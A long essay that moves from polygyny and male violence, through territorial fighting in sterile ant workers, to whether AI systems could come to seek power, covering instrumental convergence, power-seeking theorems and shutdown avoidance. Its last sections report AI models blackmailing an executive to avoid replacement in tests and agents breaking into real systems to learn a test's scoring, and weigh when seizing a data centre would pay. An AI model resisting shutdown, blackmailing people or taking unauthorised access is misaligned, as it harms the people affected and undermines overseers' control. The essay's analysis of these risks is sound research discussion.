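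Political scientists have linked polygyny to civil war, clashes between neighbouring groups in rural Africa and Boko Haram's insurgency in Nigeria. Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2025), in *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*, criticise this research for measuring polygyny imprecisely and for not separating cause from effect. Remote areas, for example, may have more polygyny because they are far from the influence of people who disapprove of it, and more conflict because they are far from the police, courts and jobs that help to keep the peace. Great inequality of wealth can also affect both polygyny and conflict.

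War may also cause polygyny. It kills more men than women, and Henrich and colleagues note that polygynous societies often fight to capture women. Researchers comparing societies after years of fighting could therefore find many polygynous marriages in violent places even if polygyny had started none of the wars.

### How everyone can marry when some men have several wives

Gaddy and colleagues mainly dispute an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that when one man marries a second wife, another man is left single. That assumption is true only if equal numbers of men and women are looking for spouses. With 40 men and 50 women, ten men can marry two women each, and the other 30 men can each marry one of the remaining 30 women.

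Such surpluses of women are common where husbands are older than their wives and the population is growing. Suppose it grows by 2% a year and men marry women ten years younger. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, but births rise by 22% over ten years, so about 122 girls are born a decade after those 105 boys. Even if nobody died, there would be 1.16 women per man.

Deaths widen the gap. A man of 45 has had ten more years in which to die than a woman of 35, and men die younger than women in most populations. If there are *R* women per man and polygynous men average 2.5 wives, the largest share of men who can be polygynous without leaving anyone single is

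$$\frac{R-1}{1.5}$$

because each of them uses up 1.5 more women than a man with one wife. With 1.16 women per man, the share is about 11%. Gaddy and colleagues used life tables to include deaths, with these results:

| Yearly population growth | Life expectancy (men, women) | Age gap between spouses | Men's age | Men who can have 2.5 wives on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45, 50 | None | 25 | 0.7% |
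| 2% | 66, 66 | 10 years | 45 | 12.1% |
| 2% | 30, 38 | 10 years | 45 | 52.3% |

Henrich and colleagues' example is still possible under the model. All 20 of their men could marry only if there were 28 women. With about 24 women, as in the middle row of the table, four or five men would be unmarried instead of eight.

### Eighty-four million census records

Gaddy and colleagues used 84.1 million records from 74 censuses taken between 1969 and 2016 in 30 countries in Africa, Asia and Oceania. Within each census, they tested whether areas where a larger share of husbands had several wives also had a larger share of men in their twenties who had never married. Areas with more polygyny tended to have more unmarried men in only six censuses (8%) and fewer in 34 (46%). The other 34 censuses showed no clear link. Negative links outnumbered positive ones in all but 28 of 116,424 variations of the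 analysis.

The Mormons did not fit the usual assumption that polygyny leaves more men unmarried, either. In the 1880 census, the 24 counties with Mormon polygyny had a smaller share of unmarried men in their twenties than counties in the Midwest, the Northeast and the rest of the West. Only the South had a smaller share. Henrich and colleagues had calculated that if 90 Mormon husbands had 183 wives, about 93 other men must have had none.

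A surplus of women explains little of this pattern. Adjusting for the local sex ratio weakened the negative links in the 34 censuses by a median of no more than 18%. Gaddy and colleagues suggest that communities with more polygyny also put more pressure on everyone to marry. In Kenya in the 1980s, for example, both men and women wanted larger families where polygyny was common. They say this explanation still needs testing.

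If it is right, however, polygyny could still keep some men single. For example, in a village where custom presses everyone to marry, 30% of men in their twenties might be single with polygyny but only 20% without it. In a nearby town where everyone is monogamous and marries late, 45% of men that age might be single. A comparison of the two places would then link polygyny to fewer single men, even though it increased their number in the village. The censuses are good evidence that polygynous places don't usually have many single men, but banning polygyny could still reduce their number.

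### Waiting for a wife

The economist Jingyuan Deng (2026) raised a similar objection in *Polygyny’s marriage squeeze is real but temporary*. Deng also argued that Gaddy and colleagues had measured polygyny badly, because they counted a man with two wives the same as a man with five and could miss wives who lived in separate dwellings. Deng instead divided the number of married women in each area by the number of married men. With this measure, most of the links between polygyny and unmarried men in their twenties became positive, and they grew stronger after adjusting for education, population density and the sex ratio.

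Deng also combined the censuses and looked at each age group separately. The link was strongest for men aged 20 to 24 and almost zero for men in their forties. Polygyny therefore seems to delay marriage for young men rather than prevent it. The letter gives 58 censuses in the text and 64 under a graph, but the pattern makes sense because, in Gaddy and colleagues' own model, a large age gap helps all men to marry eventually, partly by making them wait.

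In *Reply to Deng* (2026), Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato objected to the adjustments. If young men leave polygynous areas to look for wives elsewhere, polygyny partly determines the local sex ratio, and adjusting for that ratio distorts the estimate. They also said that Deng's new measure reproduced their own unadjusted results. This claim is hard to reconcile with Deng's statement that most of the links were positive.

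The more important disagreement is about whether delaying marriage matters. Deng points out that theories linking polygyny to violence are mostly about young unmarried men, and killing does peak in the early twenties. Gaddy and colleagues reply that men in these communities often marry between 25 and 30, earlier than in the West, and that waiting until then is no obvious reason to join Boko Haram. A man who knows he will marry at 28 is in a different position from one who expects never to marry. But neither side measured violence, so their exchange doesn't settle whether the wait makes men more dangerous.

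### What marriage rules can change

Monogamy may also have spread for reasons unrelated to male violence. Šaffa, Jaeggi, Zrzavý and Duda compared nearly 200 societies in *Monogamy arose due to inheritance, not due to social stability* (2026) and found that monogamy was strongly associated with private ownership of land and with conditions that make land scarce. A farm loses much of its value when the sons of many wives divide it. *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* offers another explanation, based on data from 29 populations. In unequal farming societies, few men were wealthy enough to marry a second wife, and very rich men gained less and less from each additional one.

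Monogamy could have made men less violent even if it spread because of inheritance. But according to the university's other account of the study, Šaffa and colleagues found that monogamy did not reliably reduce violence or increase cooperation in complex societies. Parts of Henrich and colleagues' theory are therefore plausible, especially the effect of having a family, but there is only weak evidence that banning polygyny makes a whole society more peaceful.

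There is better evidence that people take more or fewer risks depending on how a contest distributes its prizes. Henrich and colleagues cite research showing that motor races have more accidents when the gaps between prizes are larger. Managers of investment funds that are behind their rivals at mid-year move into riskier investments. Marriage rules might have a similar effect, with men taking more risks when the winners get several wives and the losers get none. Institutions can also give men a particular reason to compete. Among the Kuria of Tanzania, a young man needs cattle to pay for a bride, and his sisters' marriages bring cattle into the family. Men without sisters are much more likely to go on cattle raids.

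Men's competitive behaviour can therefore change, but the drive behind it may change much less. Even in Henrich and colleagues' theory, monogamy changes what men can gain by competing, not their evolved psychology. Rich men in monogamous countries still compete for money and political office, although winning no longer entitles them to another wife.

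## Why do sterile insect workers fight for territory?

Worker ants seize land, rob food stores, carry off other colonies' young and die in battle by the million. Rich men may go on competing for money under monogamy because wealth brought their ancestors more wives, but a similar history can't explain why most worker ants fight. These workers are females that never mate, and their mothers are queens, so they can't have inherited their aggression from workers who used it to win mates.

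Biologists call these workers sterile, although many can lay eggs. In ants, bees and wasps, females develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones. An unmated worker can therefore have sons, as *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* explains. Because she doesn't need a mate to have them, even an egg-laying worker is not fighting for mates.

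### Tournaments, borders and raids

The honeypot ant *Myrmecocystus mimicus* feeds largely on termites, which appear in unpredictable places, so a colony gains little by guarding a fixed territory. It holds off its neighbours wherever it is gathering food. *Tournaments and slavery in a desert ant* (Hölldobler, 1976) describes contests in which hundreds of workers threaten each other but rarely bite. Two opponents meet head on, turn side by side, stiffen their legs, raise their abdomens and drum on each other with their antennae. After a few seconds one, usually the smaller, gives way.

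During a contest, scouts run home and return with 100 or more reinforcements. If one colony cannot keep up, the contest moves towards its nest and may end in a raid. Lumsden and Hölldobler (1983) report in *Ritualized Combat and Intercolony Communication in Ants* that the raiders kill or drive off the queen and carry away the larvae, pupae and youngest workers. They eat some of the captives, but many others join the victors' workforce. This was the first recorded case of ants enslaving members of their own species.

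Lumsden and Hölldobler suggested that each worker might judge which side is stronger by keeping a tally of the nestmates and opponents she meets. If a share *p* of the ants present belong to her colony, the number of meetings she needs to estimate *p* to within an error *e*, with 95% reliability, is

$$M=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

A worker needs about 96 meetings to estimate each side's share of the ants to within 10 percentage points when the sides are equal, but only 35 when one side has 90% of the ants. This fits the fact that unequal contests end quickly while equal ones can last for days, but unequal contests would end quickly anyway because the weaker colony runs out of ants to send. Meetings rarely last more than 30 seconds, so 96 of them would take less than an hour, not counting the walks in between. Counting meetings therefore can't explain why some contests last for days. Lumsden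 and Hölldobler also considered simpler rules, such as reacting to the number of opponents standing around with nobody to fight.

Argentine ants in California form supercolonies, networks of nests whose workers do not attack each other but fight workers from other supercolonies to the death. The largest stretches for nearly 1,000 kilometres. In *When supercolonies collide*, Thomas, Payne-Makris and colleagues (2006) found abrupt borders at 16 places where supercolonies met, and visited nine of them every week for six months. According to *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin* (Seethaler, 2006), Thomas collected the dead along short sections of border and estimated that at least 15 million workers died in those six months around one of the smaller supercolonies, at Lake Hodges near San Diego. Moffett (2019) reports that these borders are only centimetres wide but run for kilometres,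 and that an ant that strays across one is almost certain to die.

Ant supercolonies can lose large areas to rivals over decades. *Evolution of Invasive Ant Supercolonies Across a Dynamic Social Landscape*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a new survey of 20 Californian populations. Wherever the largest supercolony had lost territory over about 25 years, the Lake Hodges supercolony had replaced it. The Lake Hodges ants carry mutations in genes associated with pesticide resistance, so success in fighting may not explain their spread.

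Other ants attack colonies to take their young. Army ants raid nests to eat the larvae and pupae, and they drive rivals from food by force of numbers (Moffett 2025). Raids by the army ant *Neivamyrmex rugulosus* can remove about 75% of the victims' brood, according to *Tricks of the trade*. Slave-making ants let some of the stolen brood grow up, and the workers that emerge feed and tend the colony that captured them. But in laboratory colonies described in *Enslaved ants*, enslaved workers of one species attacked their captors without provocation when they greatly outnumbered enslaved workers of another species.

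Stingless bees raid each other's food stores. *A Global Review of the Pests and Diseases of Stingless Bees* reports that colonies of the stingless bee *Tetragonisca angustula* have more soldiers per ordinary worker in parts of Brazil where robber bees are common. Soldiers are larger than other workers and gather no food, so these colonies devote considerable resources to defence.

### Hamilton's rule

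A gene that makes workers fight cannot spread through their offspring if they have none. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how such a gene can spread through relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. Selection favours helping a relative when

$$rb>c$$

where *r* is the helper's relatedness to those who benefit, *b* is the benefit to them and *c* is the cost to the helper.

Suppose a worker helps her mother raise extra daughters instead of having four offspring herself. Each of those offspring would have carried half of her genes, so *c* is 4 × ½ = 2. If the queen mated once, all her daughters have the same father. He has only one set of chromosomes, so they all receive the same genes from him, while any two of them share on average half of the genes they receive from their mother. Their relatedness is therefore

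$$r=\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac34$$

Three extra sisters are then worth 2.25, which is more than the worker gives up.

If the queen mated with *n* males who fathered equal shares of her daughters, many of the daughters are only half-sisters, and their average relatedness falls to ¼ + 1/(2*n*):

| Males the queen mated with | Relatedness to a sister | Sisters needed to equal four offspring | Relatedness to a sister's son |
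|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.7 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 0.15 |

Selection is therefore less likely to favour helping when the queen has many mates. But the last column shows an effect in the opposite direction. A worker's relatedness to her brothers, the queen's sons, is 0.25 however many times the queen mated. She is more closely related to her sisters' sons than to her brothers if the queen mated once, but less closely if the queen mated ten times. In the second case, she gains by stopping other workers from laying eggs.

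According to models reviewed in *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role*, the effect of a mother's single mating on the evolution of sterile workers also depends on who causes the sterility. In one analysis, single mating favours sterility if workers give up reproduction themselves, but the number of males their mother mates with makes no difference if she forces sterility on them.

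The figure of ¾ also matters less because colonies raise brothers as well as sisters. A worker who helps raise equal numbers of each is related to them by ½ on average, the same as to her own offspring. She could concentrate on sisters, but if all colonies did this, males would become scarce and each would father more young. Rautiala, Helanterä and Puurtinen (2019), in *Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis*, note that when there are three females for every male, a sister, a brother and an offspring are all equally valuable to her.

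Termites have sterile workers without this unusual genetic system. *Extraordinary siblings* points out that in species with ordinary genetics, an animal is as closely related to a full sibling as to its own offspring (½ each). Selection then favors helping if it adds more full siblings than the offspring the helper gives up.

A worker that cannot reproduce can either fight or do other work for the same family. Suppose 1,000 workers die while winning a patch of ground. If they had stayed at home, their labour would have let the colony raise 20 more new queens and males, but the food from the patch lets it raise 30 more, a net gain of ten. The workers were equally related to the 20 lost and the 30 gained, so the battle is worth fighting whether the queen mated once or ten times. In Lumsden and Hölldobler's terms, the colony loses energy and labour when a worker dies, but not a breeder.

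Territory can be worth dying for because it supplies food, which the colony uses to raise queens and males that carry copies of the workers' genes. Hölldobler (1979) likewise argued that colonies should monopolise the resources on which their reproduction depends, and that many have evolved ways to defend nest sites and foraging space against their neighbours.

The workers' victory helps because the colony can raise more new queens and males, even if none of them is any better than its rivals at winning a mate. The new queens and males still have to find mates, but this does not by itself support the mating theory, because every gene in a sexual species has to pass through mating, including genes for digesting food.

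Supercolonies fit Hamilton's rule less well. ScienceNordic's *Ants in supercolonies defy evolution* reports that their workers serve any queen in the colony, related or not. The workers are still genetically closer to ants in their own supercolony than to those in rival ones. Thomas and colleagues measured how much the frequencies of gene variants differed between nests, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The average was 0.08 for nests in the same supercolony and 0.29 for nests in different ones. But a worker who dies at the border may be helping millions of ants that are hardly closer to her genetically than the average ant in her supercolony. Her readiness to fight probably evolved in Argentina, where colonies are much smaller and clash more often.

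### When workers can take the queen's place

Workers of the Indian jumping ant, *Harpegnathos saltator*, can mate and lay fertilised eggs. Their colonies are small, averaging 65 workers in one population (Peeters, Liebig and Hölldobler, 2000, *Sexual reproduction by both queens and workers in the ponerine ant*). In earlier research, Peeters and Hölldobler dissected 865 workers from 15 colonies and found mated workers in 14 of the colonies. In most colonies that still had a queen, the mated workers had laid no eggs (Arizona State University, *Christian Peeters and Bert Hölldobler's Experiments on Reproduction in Indian Jumping Ants*).

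When an Indian jumping ant queen dies, workers duel by striking each other with their antennae. According to Popular Science's *In the battle for the crown, Indian jumping ants shrink and regrow*, up to half of them may take part in a tournament that lasts as long as 40 days and leaves five to ten winners, who become the colony's egg-layers. The fights can be fierce, but they rarely cause injuries.

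Winners gain a much longer life, living for about 1,100 days compared with 217 for ordinary workers (Yan, Opachaloemphan and colleagues, *Insulin signaling in the long-lived reproductive caste of ants*, 2022). Their brains shrink by 19% but regrow if researchers make them return to ordinary work (*Reversible plasticity in brain size, behaviour and physiology characterizes caste transitions*, 2021).

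Hamilton's rule helps to explain why workers compete to lay eggs after the queen dies. While the queen lives, a worker can help to raise sisters related to her by ¾, if the queen mated once. After the queen dies, the worker can raise her own daughters, related to her by ½, or her sisters' daughters, related by only ⅜, so she gains by laying eggs herself. These figures ignore the effect of inbreeding on relatedness, although the workers often mate with their brothers.

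Even these duels are mainly over who lays eggs, not over mates, since many of the workers have already mated before the queen dies. Yan and colleagues also found that the ability to lay eggs is not enough to start a duel. Workers injected with insulin developed more eggs than workers injected with water, but 19% of them duelled, compared with 27% of the water group. The experiment used only three colonies, so it could have missed a modest effect.

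Individuals also compete within the colony in other species where their own reproduction is at stake. The first honeybee queen to emerge kills her rivals in their cells, and if several emerge together, they usually fight until only one is left, according to *Self Assessment in Insects*. *Dominance orders, worker reproduction, and queen-worker conflict in the slave-making ant* describes how *Harpagoxenus sublaevis* workers that can lay eggs form dominance orders among themselves. Argentine ant workers live peacefully with millions of others in their supercolony but kill their neighbours across the border.

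The comparison suggests that ants fight for rank inside the colony when rank affects who reproduces, but fight outsiders for territory even when they have no prospect of reproducing. However, it covers only a few species, and they differ in other ways. For example, a worker in a colony of 65 can meet most of her rivals, which would be impossible in a supercolony.

### Fighting without a plan

When workers win a border fight, their colony gains more control of land and food, which is closer to power than to status. The victory does not obviously raise a worker's own rank. Argentine ants that have already fought foreigners attack more readily the next time, according to *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles*. This can help keep a border war going even if no ant understands what the land is for or has a plan for winning the war.

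Simple reactions can also produce the hierarchies inside a colony. *A simple behavioral model predicts the emergence of complex animal hierarchies* (Sasaki 2016) simulated ants that followed a few rules and needed no advanced cognition. When one ant could dominate another by biting her, the colony formed a linear hierarchy. When workers also restrained challengers, a single ant dominated all the others. Adding antennal duels in which both ants gain status produced a group of ants that shared the top rank, as in *Harpegnathos*.

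These insects are therefore evidence that animals can seek control of resources without competing for mates or being able to plan ahead. Selection still favoured the behaviour, because colonies whose workers won food and land raised more queens and males, which passed on the genes that made those workers fight.

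## Can a machine with no history of mating come to seek power?

Worker ants inherited their readiness to fight, but an AI system has no evolutionary past, so Pinker and LeCun see no reason why it should want to rule anyone. The main reply is that a machine that can plan doesn't need an inherited drive. It has a reason to seek control over computers, money or people if that would help it finish a task, much as a person with no interest in cars has a reason to rent one when the trains stop running.

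### Power as a means to almost anything

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and keep others from changing their goals. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Bostrom also argued that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Pinker says much the same when he separates intelligence from motivation, so the two disagree about what a machine would do once it had a goal.

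Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It could calculate more digits with more computers, and it would stop calculating if someone switched it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire computers and stay switched on, although it has never had a rival and gains nothing from outranking anyone. It would be seeking power without seeking dominance or status.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains why survival is useful for so many goals. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which leaves the world roughly as it would have been without the agent. Surviving therefore rules out almost no outcomes and usually makes others possible. There are exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to destroy itself.

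### Counting options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle mathematically whether people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine them as human. They cite Pinker and LeCun as holding this suspicion.

Suppose a machine has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a single permanent outcome, A, such as being switched off. The second leads to a room from which the machine can go on to B, C or D, which are also permanent. The machine cares only about where it ends up, and we know nothing about its goals, so each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. It will choose the first door only if its favourite is A, so three times in four it will choose the second, which keeps its options open. If the second door led to 99 outcomes, the machine would choose it 99 times in 100.

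The theorem itself compares all the ways of rearranging any given set of values, so it doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random. If the machine values the four outcomes at 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, there are 24 possible orders. A is the best outcome in six of them, and one of the others is best in the remaining 18.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as

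$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *V*\* is the most reward the machine could collect from situation *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *γ* is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. 𝔼 is the average over the goals the machine might have. If each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, the formula gives 0.5 behind the first door (the average of one random number) and 0.75 behind the second (the average of the best of three). The machine therefore has more power behind the second door, even though it assigns no value to power.

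The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. If the player is about to run into a ghost, one direction leads to "game over" and the others leave thousands of outcomes within reach. Staying alive serves most possible goals, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

The theorem covers only agents that choose perfectly in simplified worlds with a limited number of states. Beyond the theorem, Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources, leaving less for others.

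Counting outcomes can also give absurd results. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines adding a "Dreamland" that the machine can never leave, with a great many harmless states such as counting sheep. If the two-door example had a third door leading to 96 ways of counting sheep, this method would predict that the machine chooses that door 96 times in 100. Engineers could then make AI systems safe just by offering them a Dreamland. If a clever machine would see that all 96 outcomes are much the same, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to its choice. This also applies when one of the outcomes is shutdown.

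The second possibility is more plausible, but it doesn't remove the problem. A machine with almost any goal in the outside world has a reason to avoid both Dreamland and shutdown, because it could not pursue the goal in either. That reason does not depend on how many outcomes there are.

### What training changes

Developers train an AI system by rewarding some of its behaviour, which makes similar behaviour more likely. They try to reward what they want, so they don't give the system goals at random. Thorstad uses his own values to show why this matters. He might rate helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three-quarters of the ways to rearrange those numbers would make a crime his favourite option, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign the numbers at random.

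Later theorems come somewhat closer to real systems. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to agents that don't choose perfectly, including some that learn from experience. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assumed that a system had learned one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. They proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that if the system could choose whether to shut down in a new situation, it would probably avoid shutdown.

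This in effect applies the counting argument to whatever training leaves undecided. If a delivery robot never encountered an off switch in training, its rewards don't specify how it should treat one. Developers can leave less undecided by training on many more situations, including shutdown, but they cannot cover everything a capable system might encounter.

Thorstad thinks language models have already narrowed it a good deal, because they understand what people mean. Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. This is good evidence that a model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weaker evidence about what it will do hundreds of steps into a difficult task, when nobody is asking about ethics.

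### Useful, but worth pursuing?

Something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop new technology first.

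Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of completing its task if it behaves, and a 99% chance if it first succeeds in seizing control of a data centre. If it tries and fails, its owners will shut it down. If the attempt works one time in ten, trying gives the machine only a 9.9% chance of completing the task, so it should behave. The attempt would have to work at least 91% of the time to be worthwhile. But if the task is so hard that the machine has only a 5% chance without the data centre, an attempt that works one time in ten nearly doubles its chances. Machines therefore have the strongest reasons to seek power when their goals are very difficult or their attempts are very likely to succeed.

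Gallow assumed that a superintelligent machine's desires are random and asked which choices it would be more likely to make than by chance. He found a tendency to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires and to choose options that offer more choices later. He found no general tendency to seek survival, resources or self-improvement. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the result about desires in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that rational pursuit of a goal doesn't require an agent to preserve that goal.

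Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis but proves that no ranking of situations by power can predict every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two kinds of control. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to ½ and leave the others at ⅙ each. The better choice depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

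| | Expected value if three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | Expected value if one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.33 |
| Raise the chance of one outcome | 0.83 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants control that protects it from the worst case, while one that is hard to please wants control that improves its chance of the best case. Which kind counts as "more power" depends on the agent's goals. This difficulty disappears when the agent could gain nearly absolute power, which would include both kinds of control. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most informative about machines with a good chance of such power, and that we may learn little from it about machines that have to live among many strong rivals.

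Wanting some power is also very different from wanting to disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that most people want money but few rob banks, because they care about other things too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that countries can seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of foreigners. This is a good objection to the claim that catastrophe follows from intelligence and goals alone. But it assumes that the machine has other values that restrain it, and Bostrom worries about the task of giving it those values.

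The harshest recent criticism is *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arepo (2026), who disclaims expertise in the field. Arepo argues that writers have defined the thesis too vaguely for it to predict much, and that it belongs to a class of sweeping forecasts, made before there was any evidence, that have rarely come true. The first complaint is fair to many popular versions. But "incoherent" is too strong, because Tarsney and Gallow both state versions precise enough to prove or refute, though these predict less than the popular ones.

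### Goals that stop at the off switch

In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the thesis projects the lasting goals of evolved animals onto machines. A chess program plays to win, but it doesn't resist being switched off one move before checkmate. He recommends giving AI systems conditional, time-limited goals, such as doing a job only while they are running and always subject to further instructions.

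Russell's coffee-fetching robot had a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, but a robot whose goal is "bring the coffee as long as you are running" would not fail at its goal by being switched off. If developers could reliably give machines goals worded like this, much of the argument that machines will try to preserve themselves would no longer hold.

Whether they can do so is less clear. Programmers write a chess engine's objective directly, but the developers of a language model can only train it and then check how it behaves. Boudry also suggests setting the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. That would discourage open resistance, but a machine could still have a reason to hide its mistakes, for example, so that its owners don't decide to shut it down.

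Boudry quotes Pinker's line that we already know of one highly intelligent form of life that did not turn into ruthless conquerors: "They're called women." In a footnote, he concedes that women also have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone interfere with their goals. The footnote matters more to the argument than the joke because Bostrom's thesis predicts that intelligent agents will protect themselves and their goals and gather what they need, which women do. It doesn't predict that every intelligent agent enjoys conquest. Women have also conquered when they had armies, as the European queens did.

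### Pinker and Alexander

The dispute between Pinker and Scott Alexander in the autumn of 2026 was also partly about whether a machine would need a lust for power to be dangerous. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later, partly because debates "engage the psychology of dominance", and offered arguments in writing instead. His first example of a preposterous scenario was a machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. That scenario is a standard illustration of instrumental convergence, and it does not involve a drive to dominate.

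Alexander answered on 6 October, taking Pinker's four arguments in order. The first was about ability. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, so it makes little sense to extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. Alexander replied that abilities are correlated in practice. The AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, and researchers have found similar correlations within and between animal species. Alexander's argument is stronger, but it doesn't settle whether a machine would be motivated to seek power.

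In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) discusses *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI covers the land with factories and solar panels, then kills everyone because people have become "too much of an impediment." Pinker cites this alongside Alexander's estimates that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is between one in five and one in three.

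The story may reasonably seem far-fetched, but its AI kills to get land and energy, not out of hatred. It would be no less likely to do so if it lacked an alpha male's psychology. To rule out this ending, Pinker needs an argument that developers will give machines the right goals, or that people will be able to stop a machine with the wrong ones.

### Selection without sex

Even if planning doesn't lead machines to seek power, selection might. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition between companies and armies already subjects AI systems to a form of natural selection. If selfish systems do better and developers copy them more, selfishness will spread without any mating, as fighting for territory did among worker ants.

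Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied that AI development looks more like the domestication of animals. People decide which systems to copy, and they choose friendly and obedient ones. Boudry notes that some chatbots have become obsequious, which a struggle for survival would be unlikely to produce.

The disagreement depends on whether testing removes power-seeking copies of an AI agent fast enough to offset the advantage they gain from performing well. Suppose 1% of the copies tend to grab extra computing power, and this improves their performance enough that people copy them 10% more than the others in each round. They will make up about 54% of the total after 50 rounds and more than 99% after 100. But if testers find and delete a fifth of them in every round, their number relative to the others is multiplied by 0.88 each round (1.1 × 0.8), and they die out. Deleting just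 over 9% per round is enough to keep their share from growing.

Domestication therefore works if the breeders can see the trait they want to remove. People have bred gentle dogs because biting is easy to notice. An AI agent that quietly takes more access than it needs may look effective, and its developers may favour it without meaning to. Boudry accepts that the danger would be much greater if AI systems began to copy themselves outside human control, as domestic animals go feral, and suggests banning self-replicating systems. *Can goodness compete?* (Carlsmith, 2025) raises the related worry that, in the long run, good values might have a built-in disadvantage against "locust-like" ones.

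### Motives copied from people

Language models are first trained to predict text, most of which people wrote. That text includes memoirs of ambitious politicians, novels about revenge and many stories in which a computer refuses to be switched off. A model has no testosterone and no ancestors who fought for mates, but its training text includes a great deal by and about men who had both. If competition for mates shaped how men behave, it could indirectly shape how a model trained on that text behaves.

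This weakens Pinker's argument on its own terms, because a machine with no evolutionary past may still have the motives that evolution gave people. But the copying need not favour dominance, because the same library contains far more cooperation than conquest, and developers train models further to play a helpful character.

A copied motive could also be dangerous in a different way from a calculated one. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that imitation and training by reward can make models tend to seek power even when doing so serves no goal. Such a model might be expert at hacking but poor at judging whether its plan makes sense, so it could do serious damage while attempting a takeover that had no chance of succeeding. The calculation about the data centre is not reassuring in this case, because the model would not be making it.

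If machines can acquire human motives, developers might try to choose which ones. In August 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. He expects capable systems to seek survival and control as means to other goals, and he doubts that people can keep them submissive. His model is a mother and her baby, the one familiar case in which a less intelligent being has a great deal of control over a more intelligent one.

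Hinton's proposal resembles Pinker's AI that develops along female lines, but Pinker thinks a machine will be harmless unless someone gives it a drive to dominate. Hinton wants a maternal instinct because he thinks a machine will be dangerous without a reason to care. Nobody yet knows how to build such an instinct or check that it is there. Mothers are also a mixed example, since female chimpanzees and hyenas use their rank to get food for their young, and some kill other females' infants. A machine devoted to its users might seek power on their behalf, at the expense of everyone else.

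### What AI systems have done

Since 2025, AI agents have had enough skill and freedom to provide some evidence on whether a machine can come to seek power. To show that an agent wants dominance for its own sake, we would need to see it keep seeking control after control stopped helping with its task.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested AI models as email agents at fictional companies. In one test, Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it and found evidence that he was having an affair. It threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement. Models from other developers often did the same.

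Boudry thinks the models were continuing a story and wrote as characters in a thriller would. The emails were full of hints pointing towards blackmail, and a worried colleague wrote about the coming shutdown as if a friend were about to die. One result counts against the simplest version of this objection. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. However, a model absorbed in a role might also write that the story was real. The tests are compatible with either imitation or self-preservation as a means to another goal. Nothing in them suggests a wish to dominate, since the threat was meant only to prevent a replacement. Boudry accepts that a model that is only playing a part can still do harm if it has access to real email.

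In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published in August, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. This is the clearest case so far of AI systems seeking access as a means to another goal. They gained unauthorised control of other people's computers, apparently because they wanted a good score.

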